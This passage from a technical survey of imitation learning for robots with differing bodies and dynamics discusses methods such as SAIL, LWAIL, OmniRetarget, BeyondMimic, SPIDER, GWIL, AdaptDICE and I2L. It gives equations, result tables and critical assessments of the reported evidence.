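The disagreement is then at least as large as the difference in dynamics. It arises because the learner adapts to its own dynamics, so a method that removed it would pull the learner away from the demonstrated motion. Yang and colleagues' bonus is probably less harmful than this suggests, because it doesn't refer to the demonstrator's actions, but its justification no longer applies. If the learner instead copies the state-action pairs perfectly, $D_{sa}=0$, but the transitions may still differ by as much as $D_{\text{dyn}}$.

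The carts can supply numbers, with one change. In a deterministic world $D_{\text{dyn}}$ is infinite as soon as the learner makes a step that the same action would never produce in the demonstrator's body, so suppose that random gusts add noise of variance 1 to each cart's speed. Each run starts from rest and lasts one second, and the state is speed alone. The demonstrator draws its force from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The heavy learner either draws its forces from the same distribution or doubles each one:

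| Heavy cart's choice | $D_{sa}$ | $D_{\text{dyn}}$ | $D_{ss'}$ | $D_{\text{inv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forces | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Doubled forces | 1.31 | 1 | 0 | 2.31 |

Doubling the forces gives the heavy cart exactly the same distribution of speeds as the light cart, yet it looks like the worse imitation by every measure except the transition divergence. $D_{\text{dyn}}$ also changes from one row to the next, although every row uses the same two carts, because the carts differ more under strong pushes than weak ones.

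GAIL and GAIfO minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for which the chain rule takes a different form, so the identity indicates what their objectives reward but does not describe their training exactly.

### SAIL: a target for the next step and a reward for the whole

Liu and colleagues designed their method, SAIL, for learners whose dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. It combines a local part, which proposes what to do next as BCO does, with a global part, which rewards the learner for visiting demonstrated states.

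The local part starts with a network $f$ that receives the current state and predicts the demonstrator's next one. An ordinary network would do this well on the demonstrated path and unreliably off it, and a learner with a different body is often off it. Liu and colleagues therefore used a $\beta$-VAE, a network that compresses its input into a short random code and generates its output from that code. Its training objective is

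$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid s)}[\log p(s'\mid z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z\mid s)$ is the distribution of codes for state $s$, and $p(z)$ is a fixed reference distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second limits how precisely the codes identify the state, so neighbouring states receive almost the same prediction. If the learner drifts slightly, the predicted next state is therefore still on or near the demonstrated path, and moving towards it corrects the drift. Smoothing predicted actions similarly would not have the same effect, because the demonstrator's action, taken from a slightly different state, may not lead back to the path.

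An inverse dynamics model $g$, fitted on the learner's own random transitions, converts the predicted state into an action. The result defines a preference over actions,

$$p_a(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(-\left\|\frac{g(s,f(s))-a}{\sigma}\right\|^2\right)$$

which is a bell curve around the proposed action. Before practice begins, SAIL trains the policy to imitate this preference.

The global part is a reward based on the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the demonstrator's. Think of each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where moving a unit of probability from $x$ to $y$ costs $c(x,y)$:

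$$W(p,q)=\inf_{\Pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Pi}[c(x,y)]$$

The minimum is over all transport plans $\Pi$ that turn $p$ into $q$. The Wasserstein distance helps when the two distributions hardly overlap. Suppose the demonstrator always ends at position 0.5. The distance is 0.25 for a learner that always ends at 0.25 and 0.125 for one that always ends at 0.375, so it falls as the learner gets closer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ in both cases, since neither learner ever ends where the demonstrator does.

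Trying all transport plans is impractical, so SAIL uses an equivalent form,

$$W(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\sup_{\|\phi\|_L\leq 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}[\phi(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}[\phi(s)]$$

where $\phi$ may change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states. A network learns $\phi$ and plays the role of the discriminator, with high values for states typical of the demonstrator. At step $i$ of a run of length $T$, the learner receives

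$$r(s_i,s_{i+1})=\frac{1}{T}\big[\phi(s_{i+1})-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\phi(s)\big]$$

These rewards add up to minus the estimated distance, so a higher return means a closer match.

Finally, SAIL updates the policy by maximizing

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_a(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

$L^{\text{CLIP}}$ comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the preference $p_a$. Training then repeats a cycle in which the learner practises, $\phi$ and the inverse model update on the new data, and the policy updates again.

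Liu and colleagues tested each part alone on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with identical dynamics and 20 demonstrations. The combination did best and the Wasserstein reward alone did worst. They attribute the Wasserstein reward's poor result to the lack of any constraint on successive states, as in the example of the cycles. That can't be the whole explanation, because HalfCheetah's state includes its velocities. The local preference alone gradually failed once the learner had drifted far from the demonstrations.

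### SAIL on altered bodies

In the main test, six learners with altered bodies learned from demonstrations by the standard Ant and the standard Swimmer, a simulated jointed robot that swims. The heavy Ant had twice the normal density and twice the motor gear, and the light Ant had a tenth of the normal density. The disabled Ant's two front legs were three quarters of their normal length. The heavy Swimmer had 2.5 times the normal density, the light Swimmer had a twentieth, and the disabled Swimmer had segments of changed length. AIRL, one of the comparison methods, infers a reward and was designed to cope with changed dynamics.

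| Learner | SAIL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeavyAnt | 5608 | 551 | -1089 | -62 |
| LightAnt | 4335 | 4937 | -972 | -626 |
| DisabledAnt | 3306 | 1042 | -1034 | -3253 |
| HeavySwimmer | 286 | 256 | 255 | 301 |
| LightSwimmer | 343 | 278 | -4 | 68 |
| DisabledSwimmer | 288 | 249 | 228 | 283 |

SAIL had the highest return in four of the six environments. Cloning had a higher return on LightAnt, and AIRL did on HeavySwimmer, although Liu and colleagues write that SAIL led in every environment. On HeavyAnt, SAIL reached about 91% of the standard Ant's return of 6157.

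The huge margins over GAIL and AIRL on the Ant are much less informative than they look, because both methods did badly even when the learner and demonstrator had the same body. With 50 demonstrations on the unmodified Ant, GAIL reached only 284 and AIRL scored -394, so dynamics mismatch can't fully explain their low scores. GAIL had done well in Ho and Ermon's own tests, so the more likely causes are the implementation, the settings or the limit of under a million practice steps. GAIL's Swimmer results also suggest that mismatch wasn't the main problem, since it scored slightly better on the heavy body (255) than on the normal one (247).

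Behavioural cloning is the more useful comparison because it worked on the unmodified Ant, with a return of 5853 from 50 demonstrations. On HeavyAnt and DisabledAnt, its return fell to 551 and 1042. Liu and colleagues explain that copied actions took these two bodies into dangerous states, whereas on the other four bodies cloning only made movement less efficient. This is decent evidence that SAIL can succeed where copied actions fail, and that copied actions sometimes still work after a tenfold change in density.

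However, HeavyAnt is an odd test of a heavier robot because it changes motor force as well as mass. Doubling both a cart's mass and the force its motor delivers for each command would leave the original commands working perfectly. Given cloning's score, the Ant's changes evidently don't cancel out in this way, but they don't simply make the robot too heavy for its motors either.

Liu and colleagues did not include BCO or GAIfO in this comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from SAIL's particular design and how much from using states at all. The closest substitute is a version in their test of $\beta$ that replaces the $\beta$-VAE with an ordinary network, an approach they describe as very similar to BCO.

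| $\beta$ | HalfCheetah, same dynamics, after pre-training | HeavyAnt, after pre-training | HeavyAnt, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2008 | 259 | 282 |
| 0.15 | 2653 | 1150 | 1503 |
| 0.1 | 7102 | 1219 | 5208 |
| 0.05 | 5933 | 988 | 4851 |
| 0.01 | 5893 | 741 | 1921 |
| 0.005 | 4415 | 321 | 399 |
| Ordinary network | 4760 | 359 | -62 |

The $\beta$-VAE seems to matter on HeavyAnt, where the ordinary network ended with a return of -62. But only two of the six values of $\beta$ gave a return above 2000. If $\beta$ is too small, the predictor follows the demonstrations so closely that it can no longer correct drift, and if $\beta$ is too large, the predictions become inaccurate. Small values did far less damage on HalfCheetah, where the dynamics were unchanged. This sensitivity is awkward because someone without a reward function has no obvious way to tell that $\beta=0.1$ works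 and $\beta=0.01$ doesn't.

Predicting states instead of actions was important too. On the same 50 HalfCheetah demonstrations, a VAE that predicted actions scored 231 at $\beta=0.1$, while the one that predicted states scored 7102.

SAIL's main result on HeavyAnt is 5608, with a reported spread of 58, but the $\beta$ test gives 4851 at SAIL's stated setting of $\beta=0.05$. The spread probably comes from repeated trials of one trained policy, and separate training runs appear to vary much more. Smaller differences, such as 286 against 301 on HeavySwimmer, are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

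### Which distance between states?

The Wasserstein distance depends on the cost $c(x,y)$ of moving between two states, and SAIL, like most such methods, in effect uses the straight-line distance between their coordinates. This can be misleading because two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together, but an agent may have to walk a long way between them.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the coordinates with learned ones. Their method, LWAIL, first collects 10,000 transitions from random behaviour in the learner's environment, about 1% as many as it later uses for practice. From these it learns a function $V(s,s_+,z)$, which estimates how often an agent that starts in $s$ and heads for $z$ will visit $s_+$, with later visits counting for less. No actions are necessary. The function has the form

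$$V(s,s_+,z)=\varphi(s)^{\top}\,T(z)\,\psi(s_+)$$

and LWAIL keeps only $\varphi(s)$, a list of numbers that describes where an agent can get to from $s$. The straight-line distance between $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$ then serves as the cost. After that the method is conventional: a discriminator compares pairs of successive states in the new coordinates, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on its output.

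The new distance helped considerably when the dynamics were unchanged. Yang and colleagues gave each method a single demonstration on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, and scaled the returns so that 100 is roughly expert performance. LWAIL averaged 99 with the new distance and 74 with the ordinary one, with most of the difference coming from Walker2D and Ant. GAIfO and BCO, both from 2018, averaged 39 and 13, so they are no longer competitive when demonstrations are this scarce.

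In principle, this distance should also suit a learner with a different body, because it comes from the learner's own transitions and so reflects what is easy or hard for that learner. The paper tests this only once, with a test from Ma and colleagues in which the demonstrator is a HalfCheetah with a torso half the normal length and the learner has the normal torso. LWAIL scored 24.3 with a spread of 4.5, SMODICE scored 23.2 with a spread of 7.4, and SAIL scored 0.

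LWAIL's scores don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it is robust to mismatched dynamics. It scored 90 on HalfCheetah when the bodies were the same, and lost nearly three quarters of that when they differed. Its lead over SMODICE is well within the spread, and the competitors' scores come from Ma and colleagues' paper rather than from new runs under the same conditions. SMODICE also learns from a fixed log, while LWAIL's standard procedure includes a million steps of practice. SAIL's score of zero is surprising given its HeavyAnt result, though Liu and colleagues never tried it on this pair of bodies.

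Another experiment added random noise to LWAIL's actions. Performance barely changed at low noise, but at the highest noise level, average performance fell from 96 to 46. This tests tolerance of unpredictable outcomes more than adaptation to a changed body, because the noise doesn't change the average action.

The experiment doesn't show why halving the torso hurt performance so much. One possible explanation is that LWAIL matches transitions, some of which the normal cheetah may be unable to make. But SMODICE matches only states and did no better. Another is that the same state means something different on each body. With a longer torso, the same joint angles put the feet in different places relative to each other, and a better measure of distance can't determine whether the learner should match the joint angles or the foot positions.

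## Matching states between different bodies

The two HalfCheetahs had the same state variables, so one state could be subtracted from the other. An Ant and a point that slides around a plane have different numbers of variables. To compare them, one needs a function $f_E$ that converts the demonstrator's states into a shared description, and a function $f_L$ that does the same for the learner's. State matching can then compare $f_E(s)$ with $f_L(s)$. One can obtain these functions by selecting coordinates that both bodies have, working out the correspondence by hand from their geometry, or learning it from data.

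### Selecting shared coordinates

Liu and colleagues tried the simplest option in a U-shaped maze, where an Ant had to reach the far side by following successful runs of a point mass. The first two of the Ant's 30 state variables are its x-y position, and both functions kept only those two.

SAIL needed few changes. The $\beta$-VAE learned from the point mass's path to propose the next x-y position. The inverse dynamics model then took this position and the Ant's full state and returned the joint commands. It needed the full state because the commands that move the Ant left depend on where its legs are. After one million training steps, the Ant reached the far side in about 80% of trials.

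The point mass has no legs, so the Ant must have learned to walk from its own practice, which involved travelling between random locations in the maze. The demonstrations mainly contributed the route, which is useful, but the 80% figure doesn't show how much harder the task would have been without them.

Liu and colleagues had to know in advance which coordinates the two bodies shared. They also chose a task in which only position matters. If the Ant had to keep a tray level, x and y would not be enough, so the right choice of coordinates depends on what the demonstrator wanted.

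### Retargeting human motion

A humanoid robot that copies a dance has to match much more than its position on the floor. Fortunately, people and humanoids both have hands, knees and feet, so an engineer can specify the correspondence directly. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Motion capture or video provides the positions of a person's body parts over time.
2. An optimizer finds, for each frame, the robot joint angles that best reproduce the person's pose. This is called retargeting, and its output is the reference motion.
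3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, in a simulator of the robot, to stay close to the reference.

Retargeting handles the difference in shape, while the policy handles the difference in dynamics because it can output whatever motor commands make this particular robot follow the reference motion.

A basic retargeter scales the person's body to the robot's size and then matches points such as the hands and feet. This can fail when the person touches something. Suppose a person 1.8 m tall holds a box 40 cm wide, with one hand on each side. A Unitree G1 is about 1.3 m tall, so the retargeter shrinks the body to roughly 70% and puts the hands 28 cm apart. The box is still 40 cm wide, so each hand ends up 6 cm inside it.

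Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, avoid this by including the surroundings in the match. They connect points on the body, the object and the ground into a mesh, and describe each point $p_i$ by its offset from the average of its neighbours:

$$L(p_i)=p_i-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}p_j$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of point $i$. When the hand touches the box, its neighbours include points on the box, so preserving the offset tends to keep the hand against the surface. For each frame $t$, the optimizer chooses the robot's position and joint angles $q_t$ to minimize

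$$\sum_i\big\|L(p_i^{\text{human}})-L(p_i^{\text{robot}}(q_t))\big\|^2+\|q_t-q_{t-1}\|_Q^2$$

The second term penalizes sudden changes between frames, weighted by the matrix $Q$. The solution must also satisfy hard constraints: no body part may pass through another object, joints must stay within their position and speed limits, and a foot that was still in the recording must stay still on the robot.

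### Tracking the reference

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, give a typical reward for the third step:

$$r=\sum_{\chi\in\{p,R,v,\omega\}}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar e_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right)-\lambda_l r_{\text{limit}}-\lambda_s r_{\text{smooth}}-\lambda_c r_{\text{contact}}$$

The four errors $\bar e_\chi$ concern position, rotation, velocity and angular velocity. Each is a squared error averaged over selected body parts, and $\sigma_\chi$ sets how large an error the reward tolerates. The three penalties discourage the robot from exceeding its joint limits, changing its commands abruptly and hitting itself.

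This reward compares the robot with the reference at a particular moment, so it enforces the order and pace of the motion, which comparing visitation distributions does not. It also doesn't require training a discriminator.

The exponential gives a robot hardly any guidance once it is far from the reference motion. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.3 m, the position term is 0.89 when every part is off by 0.1 m, 0.37 at 0.3 m and 0.02 at 0.6 m, and it is nearly flat beyond that. Liao and colleagues therefore end a training episode once the robot's height, tilt, hands or feet deviate too far. The next episode starts partway through the reference, with the robot already in roughly the right pose and moving at the right speed.

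Training episodes start more often from passages where the policy has been failing. This made a large difference for long recordings. With uniformly chosen starts, the policy was still failing on three recordings of about three minutes each after 30,000 training iterations, but it succeeded on all three within 10,000 when the starts favoured difficult passages.

Liao and colleagues also make the reward less sensitive to location by moving the reference to the robot's current horizontal position and heading before comparing most body parts. A robot pushed half a metre sideways can then continue its dance without lunging back to the original spot.

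The policy's actions are target positions for the joints, but the joint controllers are deliberately soft, so the joints don't simply move to those targets. The torque depends on the gap between the target and the actual joint position. A policy can therefore produce more force by setting a target beyond the intended position, much as the heavy cart doubles its force.

Liao and colleagues trained policies on 25 randomly chosen recordings from LAFAN1, a collection of human motion capture. The policies completed all 25 motions in a second simulator. The researchers then tried 29 difficult clips on a real G1, including cartwheels and jumps with a full turn. They used the same training settings throughout, without the kind of simulator correction used in ASAP. They describe the results as strong, with occasional failures when the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. But completing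 a motion is a fairly loose standard because it doesn't measure how closely the robot followed the person.

### How much the retargeting matters

OmniRetarget's own evaluation is more informative about step 2, because Yang and colleagues changed only the retargeter. They selected 39 challenging motions and used BeyondMimic's training settings without tuning them. A policy succeeded in simulation if it never deviated far enough to end the run early.

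| Motions | OmniRetarget | PHC | GMR | VideoMimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying objects | 82.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% | 3.9% |
| Moving over terrain | 94.7% | 52.6% | 78.9% | 51.8% |

PHC and GMR match points on the body without accounting for the surroundings. VideoMimic penalizes collisions with terrain but still allows them. On flat ground, OmniRetarget and a public set of motions retargeted by Unitree both reached 100% success, so accounting for the surroundings seems to matter mainly when the robot touches something other than the floor.

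The difference between OmniRetarget and GMR on terrain could easily be luck. The reported percentages and spreads match what 18 successes in 19 motions would give for OmniRetarget and 15 in 19 for GMR. OmniRetarget's differences from PHC and VideoMimic are larger.

The object results also show why measuring contact time isn't enough. GMR kept the hands in contact with the object for 99% of the required time, slightly more than OmniRetarget's 96%. But GMR's hands sank into the object to an average maximum depth of 8.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for OmniRetarget, and its policies succeeded far less often.

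A wall flip on the real G1 required a looser match. A human foot can bend to grip the wall, while the robot's rigid foot has to lie flatter against it. Yang and colleagues removed the reward for matching the foot joint's orientation and raised the permitted position error of the hands and feet from 0.25 to 0.5 m. The robot then succeeded in all five attempts.

### Retargeting with physics

OmniRetarget limits positions and speeds but not forces. The light cart's path may therefore satisfy every limit even though the heavy cart, with its weak motor, can't follow it. The tracking policy would then have to learn a similar path that the heavy cart can follow.

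Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIDER*, move that work into the retargeting step. They start from an ordinary retargeted reference $x^{\text{ref}}$ and search for commands $u_t$ that keep a simulated robot near it. Apart from an extra term for the final state, their objective is

$$\min_{u}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\|x_{t+1}-x^{\text{ref}}_{t+1}\|_Q^2+\|u_t\|_R^2\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,t)$$

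where $f$ is the simulator and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight the errors and the effort. The search adds random noise to a sequence of commands many times, simulates each version, and averages the noise with more weight on the versions that did well. It then repeats this around the new sequence, with smaller noise as it proceeds. For the heavy cart, and a small enough penalty on effort, it would settle near full force and reach about 0.375 instead of 0.5. That path is less faithful to the demonstration, but the cart can actually follow it.

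Contact makes the search harder, because there are often several ways to hold an object. If the human held a cup by its handle, the search may settle on a grip around the rim. Pan and colleagues' method can add a virtual force that holds the object against the intended parts of the hand, and relax it as the search proceeds.

The robot hands' scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the object followed its recorded path. On recordings from the OakInk dataset, the average rose from 11 with purely geometric retargeting to 49 with SPIDER, and to 57 with the virtual force. SPIDER scored only slightly higher than two methods that train a separate policy for every recording (22 against 19, and 44 against 41). These differences are very small compared with the variation between recordings, but SPIDER was at least 25 times as fast.

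On eight randomly chosen humanoid motions, SPIDER reduced the average error in pelvis position from GMR's 4.1 cm to 0.23 cm, and the average joint error from 6.2 to 0.75 degrees. On one object-carrying motion, the object's position error fell from 1.18 to 0.18 cm, while the joint error rose from 0.57 to 0.83 degrees. A slightly worse pose is usually acceptable if it puts the object in the right place. All of these errors were measured in simulated replays of optimized commands, so they don't show how accurately a learned policy would track the motion on a real robot.

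Pan and colleagues also tested whether better references lead to better policies. They reconstructed a person's pouring motion from video, but the hand blocked the camera's view and the cup drifted out of the retargeted hand. Across seven training runs, policies that tracked this reference completed 7% of the task on average. When SPIDER repaired the reference first, they completed 99%. The typical benefit is probably smaller, because this was a single task with an obviously broken reference.

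Results also depend on the target hand. Pan and colleagues applied the same search procedure to 3,827 human demonstrations on four robot hands. Three hands scored between 66 and 68, and the fourth scored 44. A correspondence may therefore need to be checked separately on each new body.

SPIDER produces a fixed sequence of commands, not a policy. Pan and colleagues replayed such sequences on a real arm and hand, for example to unplug a charger, and found that the replay fails if the object starts too far from its expected position. A robot that has to respond to what happens during the task still needs a tracking policy.

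### Comparing distances within each body

Retargeting depends on an engineer knowing which body parts correspond. The match is easy to see between a person and a humanoid, but much less obvious between a cheetah and a two-legged walker. Many earlier methods learned the correspondence from proxy tasks that both bodies could already perform well, so they cannot be used with a new robot that has not yet learned any such tasks.

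Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, found a way to do without proxy tasks. Their method, GWIL, never compares a demonstrator's state with a learner's state directly. It compares distances between the demonstrator's own states with distances between the learner's own states, using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathcal{GW}^2=\min_u\sum_{x,x',y,y'}\big|d_E(x,x')-d_L(y,y')\big|^2\,u_{x,y}\,u_{x',y'}$$

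Here $x$ and $x'$ are state-action pairs visited by the demonstrator, and $y$ and $y'$ are pairs visited by the learner. The coupling $u_{x,y}$ is the share of probability that matches $x$ with $y$. The sum is small if pairs that are close together for the demonstrator are matched with pairs that are close together for the learner, and likewise for pairs that are far apart. The two bodies can have different numbers of variables.

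In each training round, GWIL runs the learner, finds a coupling that minimizes the sum, and gives every visited pair a reward equal to the negative of its contribution to that sum. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy.

However, different behaviours can have the same internal distances. Suppose the demonstrator visits positions 0, 1 and 3, in that order. The distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. A learner that visits 10, 11 and 13 has the same distances, and so does one that visits 13, 12 and 10. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator is zero for both learners, although one moves forward and the other backward.

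Like other comparisons of visitation distributions, it also ignores the order of states, so the distance is again zero for a learner that visits 13, 11 and 10. Adding velocity to the state wouldn't help, because reversing the sign of every velocity doesn't change the size of the differences between them.

Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They prove that if the learner's world is a relabelled copy of the demonstrator's, with the same distances, dynamics and rewards, then GWIL's ideal solution is an optimal policy up to an isometry, a change that preserves distances. This was harmless in a mirrored maze, since every such policy still reached the goal. But when a walker imitated a running cheetah, it learned to run forward in some training attempts and backward in others. One can repeat the training and keep a forward-moving policy, but someone has to know which direction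 is correct.

A change in dynamics causes another difficulty because it can change the distances between actions. If the light cart alternates between forces of 1 and -1, its actions are 2 apart. The heavy cart needs forces of 2 and -2 to produce the same motion, and these are 4 apart, so GWIL with Euclidean distance penalizes the heavy cart even when it reproduces the motion perfectly. The theorem permits a different scale for each cart's forces, but choosing the right scale requires knowing how the dynamics differ.

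Knowing a few matching states in advance can remove some of the ambiguity. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions keypoint-guided transport, which uses such partial correspondences. In the example above, knowing that position 0 corresponds to 10 rules out the mirrored match, but the learner could still visit the right positions in the wrong order.

### Adding a few demonstrations from the learner's own body

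Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, use a small amount of expert data from the target body to pin down the correspondence. Their method, AdaptDICE, can work with a single demonstration by that body, together with a log of mostly random behaviour. It also has plentiful data from the source body, and it learns without any further practice:

1. On the source data, it learns a function $Q$ that estimates how valuable each action is in each state, along with weights for imitating good behaviour.
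2. On the target data, a discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstration from the whole log. Its output becomes a reward $r(s,a)$, which is high for actions typical of the demonstration.
3. Two networks learn the correspondence. $G(s)$ converts a target state into a source state, and $H(s,a)$ converts a target action into a source action.
4. The method clones actions from the target log, with more weight on those that appear good according to the source data, the target data or both.

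The correspondence comes from minimizing

$$\mathbb E\Big|r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'}\big[Q(G(s'),H(s',a'))\big]-Q(G(s),H(s,a))\Big|$$

The value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, even after translation into the source body's states and actions. The demonstration breaks GWIL's symmetry because, if the target body runs forward in it, running backward earns less reward. However, the loss contains only values, so $G$ may match two states because they are equally valuable, even if their poses have nothing in common.

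The results below compare AdaptDICE with a version that learns only from target data. Each score averages five training runs, with the reported spread in brackets. GWIL was trained on a fixed log here, although Fickinger and colleagues designed it to learn by practising, so its poor scores are not a fair test of the original method.

| Target task | AdaptDICE | Target data only | GWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
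| Hopper | 2290 (329) | 2534 (200) | 10 (0.03) |
| Ant | 3673 (451) | 3922 (247) | -2892 (17) |
| HalfCheetah | 4171 (2659) | -2 (2) | -801 (229) |
| Block lifting | 38.5 (13.9) | 11.9 (13.3) | 0.01 (0.001) |
| Door opening | 139.5 (30.8) | 58.1 (7.3) | 34.5 (46.0) |
| Table wiping | 19.7 (18.5) | 13.9 (13.0) | 0.03 (0.6) |

The last three tasks transfer behaviour from a Panda robot arm to a UR5e arm. The source data clearly helped with lifting blocks and opening doors. It also improved a poor result on HalfCheetah, though scores varied widely between training runs. On Hopper and Ant, the average score was higher without the source data.

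AdaptDICE is supposed to avoid such losses by relying on whichever body gives the more accurate weights. The theory shows that this works if the errors of both sets of weights are known, but Chu and colleagues have to estimate them. They measure the target error by how much the target weights have recently changed, and the source error by how far the source weights differ from the current target weights. If the target weights converge to wrong values, their estimated error will still be low, and the method will rely on them more. β, the share given to the source weights, is therefore a poor guide to whether transfer is helping.

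AdaptDICE's score also rose with five target demonstrations instead of one, to 9296 on HalfCheetah and 65.1 on block lifting. Recording four more demonstrations on the robot itself, if feasible, may be a better use of effort than building a more elaborate correspondence.

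## Handling demonstrated moves the learner cannot make

The learner may be unable to get from one target state to the next, even when a good correspondence gives it a target for every moment of the demonstration. For example, the heavy cart with the weak motor has the same state variables as the light cart, but it can't travel 0.5 from rest in one second. One remedy is to replace the demonstration with a surrogate demonstrator, which is behaviour generated under the learner's own dynamics. Another is to keep the original demonstrations but give less weight to moves the learner can't make.

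### What the discriminator rewards

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator in GAIfO, which compares transitions, is

$$D^*(s,s')=\frac{\rho_E(s,s')}{\rho_E(s,s')+\rho_\pi(s,s')}$$

If the learner can't make any of the demonstrated transitions, $D^*$ is 0 for everything it does. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* points out that a powerful discriminator can then reach perfect accuracy and stop providing informative rewards. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the weak cart gets a reward of 0 whether it moves 0.25 or 0.375, although 0.375 is closer to the demonstration. A real discriminator is imperfect and may provide some guidance at first, but it provides less as its accuracy improves.

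The reward can favor the wrong behavior if the learner can make only a few of the demonstrated transitions. Suppose a walking robot stands still for 2% of the demonstration, and the learner can stand still but can't reproduce any of the strides. If the learner stands still all the time, $D^*$ is $0.02/1.02$, and it earns about 0.02 per step. Its attempts at a stride earn 0. Standing still therefore earns more, even if an imperfect stride would have carried the robot forward.

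Some methods use the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ instead, which is negative whenever $D$ is below one half. At $D=0.01$ it is about -4.6 per step. If a fall ends the run, the total reward is about -92 for falling after 20 steps and about -4,600 for staying upright for 1,000 steps, so the learner gets a higher total reward by falling.

### I2L: imitating the learner's own best attempts

Gangwani and Peng avoid this by having the discriminator compare the learner with its own best past attempts. Their method, I2L, starts from a form of reward inference. A network $f_\omega(s,a)$ scores state-action pairs, and trajectories with higher total scores are more probable:

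$$p_\omega(\tau)=\frac{p_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{f_\omega(s_t,a_t)}}{Z(\omega)}$$

$Z(\omega)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Fitting the network to the demonstrator means maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f_\omega(s,a)]-\log Z(\omega)$, but this requires the demonstrator's actions, which a state-only demonstration doesn't contain.

Gangwani and Peng therefore introduce a surrogate with distribution $\tilde\rho$, whose actions are known. Assume that $f_\omega$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between state-action pairs. Then for any pair $x$ from the demonstrator and $x'$ from the surrogate,

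$$f_\omega(x)\geq f_\omega(x')-L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Averaging this over the transport plan that moves one distribution onto the other with the least work gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f_\omega]\geq\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[f_\omega]-L\,W(\rho_E,\tilde\rho)$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Subtracting $\log Z(\omega)$ from both sides yields a lower bound on the original objective. I2L raises this bound by fitting $f_\omega$ to the surrogate and by moving the surrogate closer to the demonstrator.

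The surrogate is simply a buffer of five trajectories. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The learner runs its policy and records its states and actions.
2. A second network learns to give high scores to the demonstrator's states and low scores to those in the buffer.
3. Each trajectory receives the average score of its states. A new trajectory replaces the worst one in the buffer if its score is higher.
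4. A discriminator compares the buffer's state-action pairs with those of the current policy, and reinforcement learning updates the policy.

Comparing actions is reasonable again in step 4 because both sets come from the same body. If the weak cart tries forces of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5, it moves 0.2, 0.275 and 0.375 respectively. The last attempt scores best, so the policy moves towards a force of 1.5. Every trajectory in the buffer is feasible because the learner has already produced it.

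The theory doesn't fully cover this procedure, because the bound measures distance between state-action pairs while step 2 compares only states. Ignoring actions helps when the dynamics differ. A heavy cart with a strong motor can reproduce the light cart's motion exactly, but its forces are still 1 away from the demonstrated ones, so the distance in the bound can't fall below 1. Gangwani and Peng found that the gap in the bound generally shrank during training, but they measured it against separate experts trained in the learner's own environment, which avoids the problem of mismatched actions.

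The I2L experiments used one state-only demonstration of 1,000 states and averaged results over eight training runs. Doubling the density of HalfCheetah's body cut the return of GAIL with a discriminator on single states from 5974 to 923, and I2L's return from 5240 to 3975. I2L kept about 76% of its original return and GAIL about 15%, although GAIL had the higher return when the densities were equal. On Hopper, tripling the joint friction cut GAIL's return from 2130 to 810 and I2L's from 2751 to 2084.

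The buffer's size mattered little on half-gravity HalfCheetah, where one trajectory worked well and 50 did only slightly worse than five. On the half-gravity Ant, however, I2L's return was about half its return under equal gravity. A change in the body doesn't always hurt performance, since GAIfO did slightly better on an Ant of doubled density (3667) than on the normal one (3452).

I2L can only imitate what the learner has already done. If none of the learner's attempts resembles the demonstration, the buffer contains the best of these poor attempts, and progress depends on random variation in the policy producing better ones.

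### AILO: choosing the nearest possible step

AILO, the method in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, builds its surrogate one step at a time. It trains an intermediary policy, the advisor $\pi_a$, to choose, in each demonstrated state, the action that takes the learner as close as possible to the next demonstrated state. For the weak cart at rest, that action is a force of 1.5.

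The natural objective is to make the advisor's transitions probable under the demonstrator's distribution:

$$\max_{\pi_a}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_L(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\log\rho_E(s,s')\big]$$

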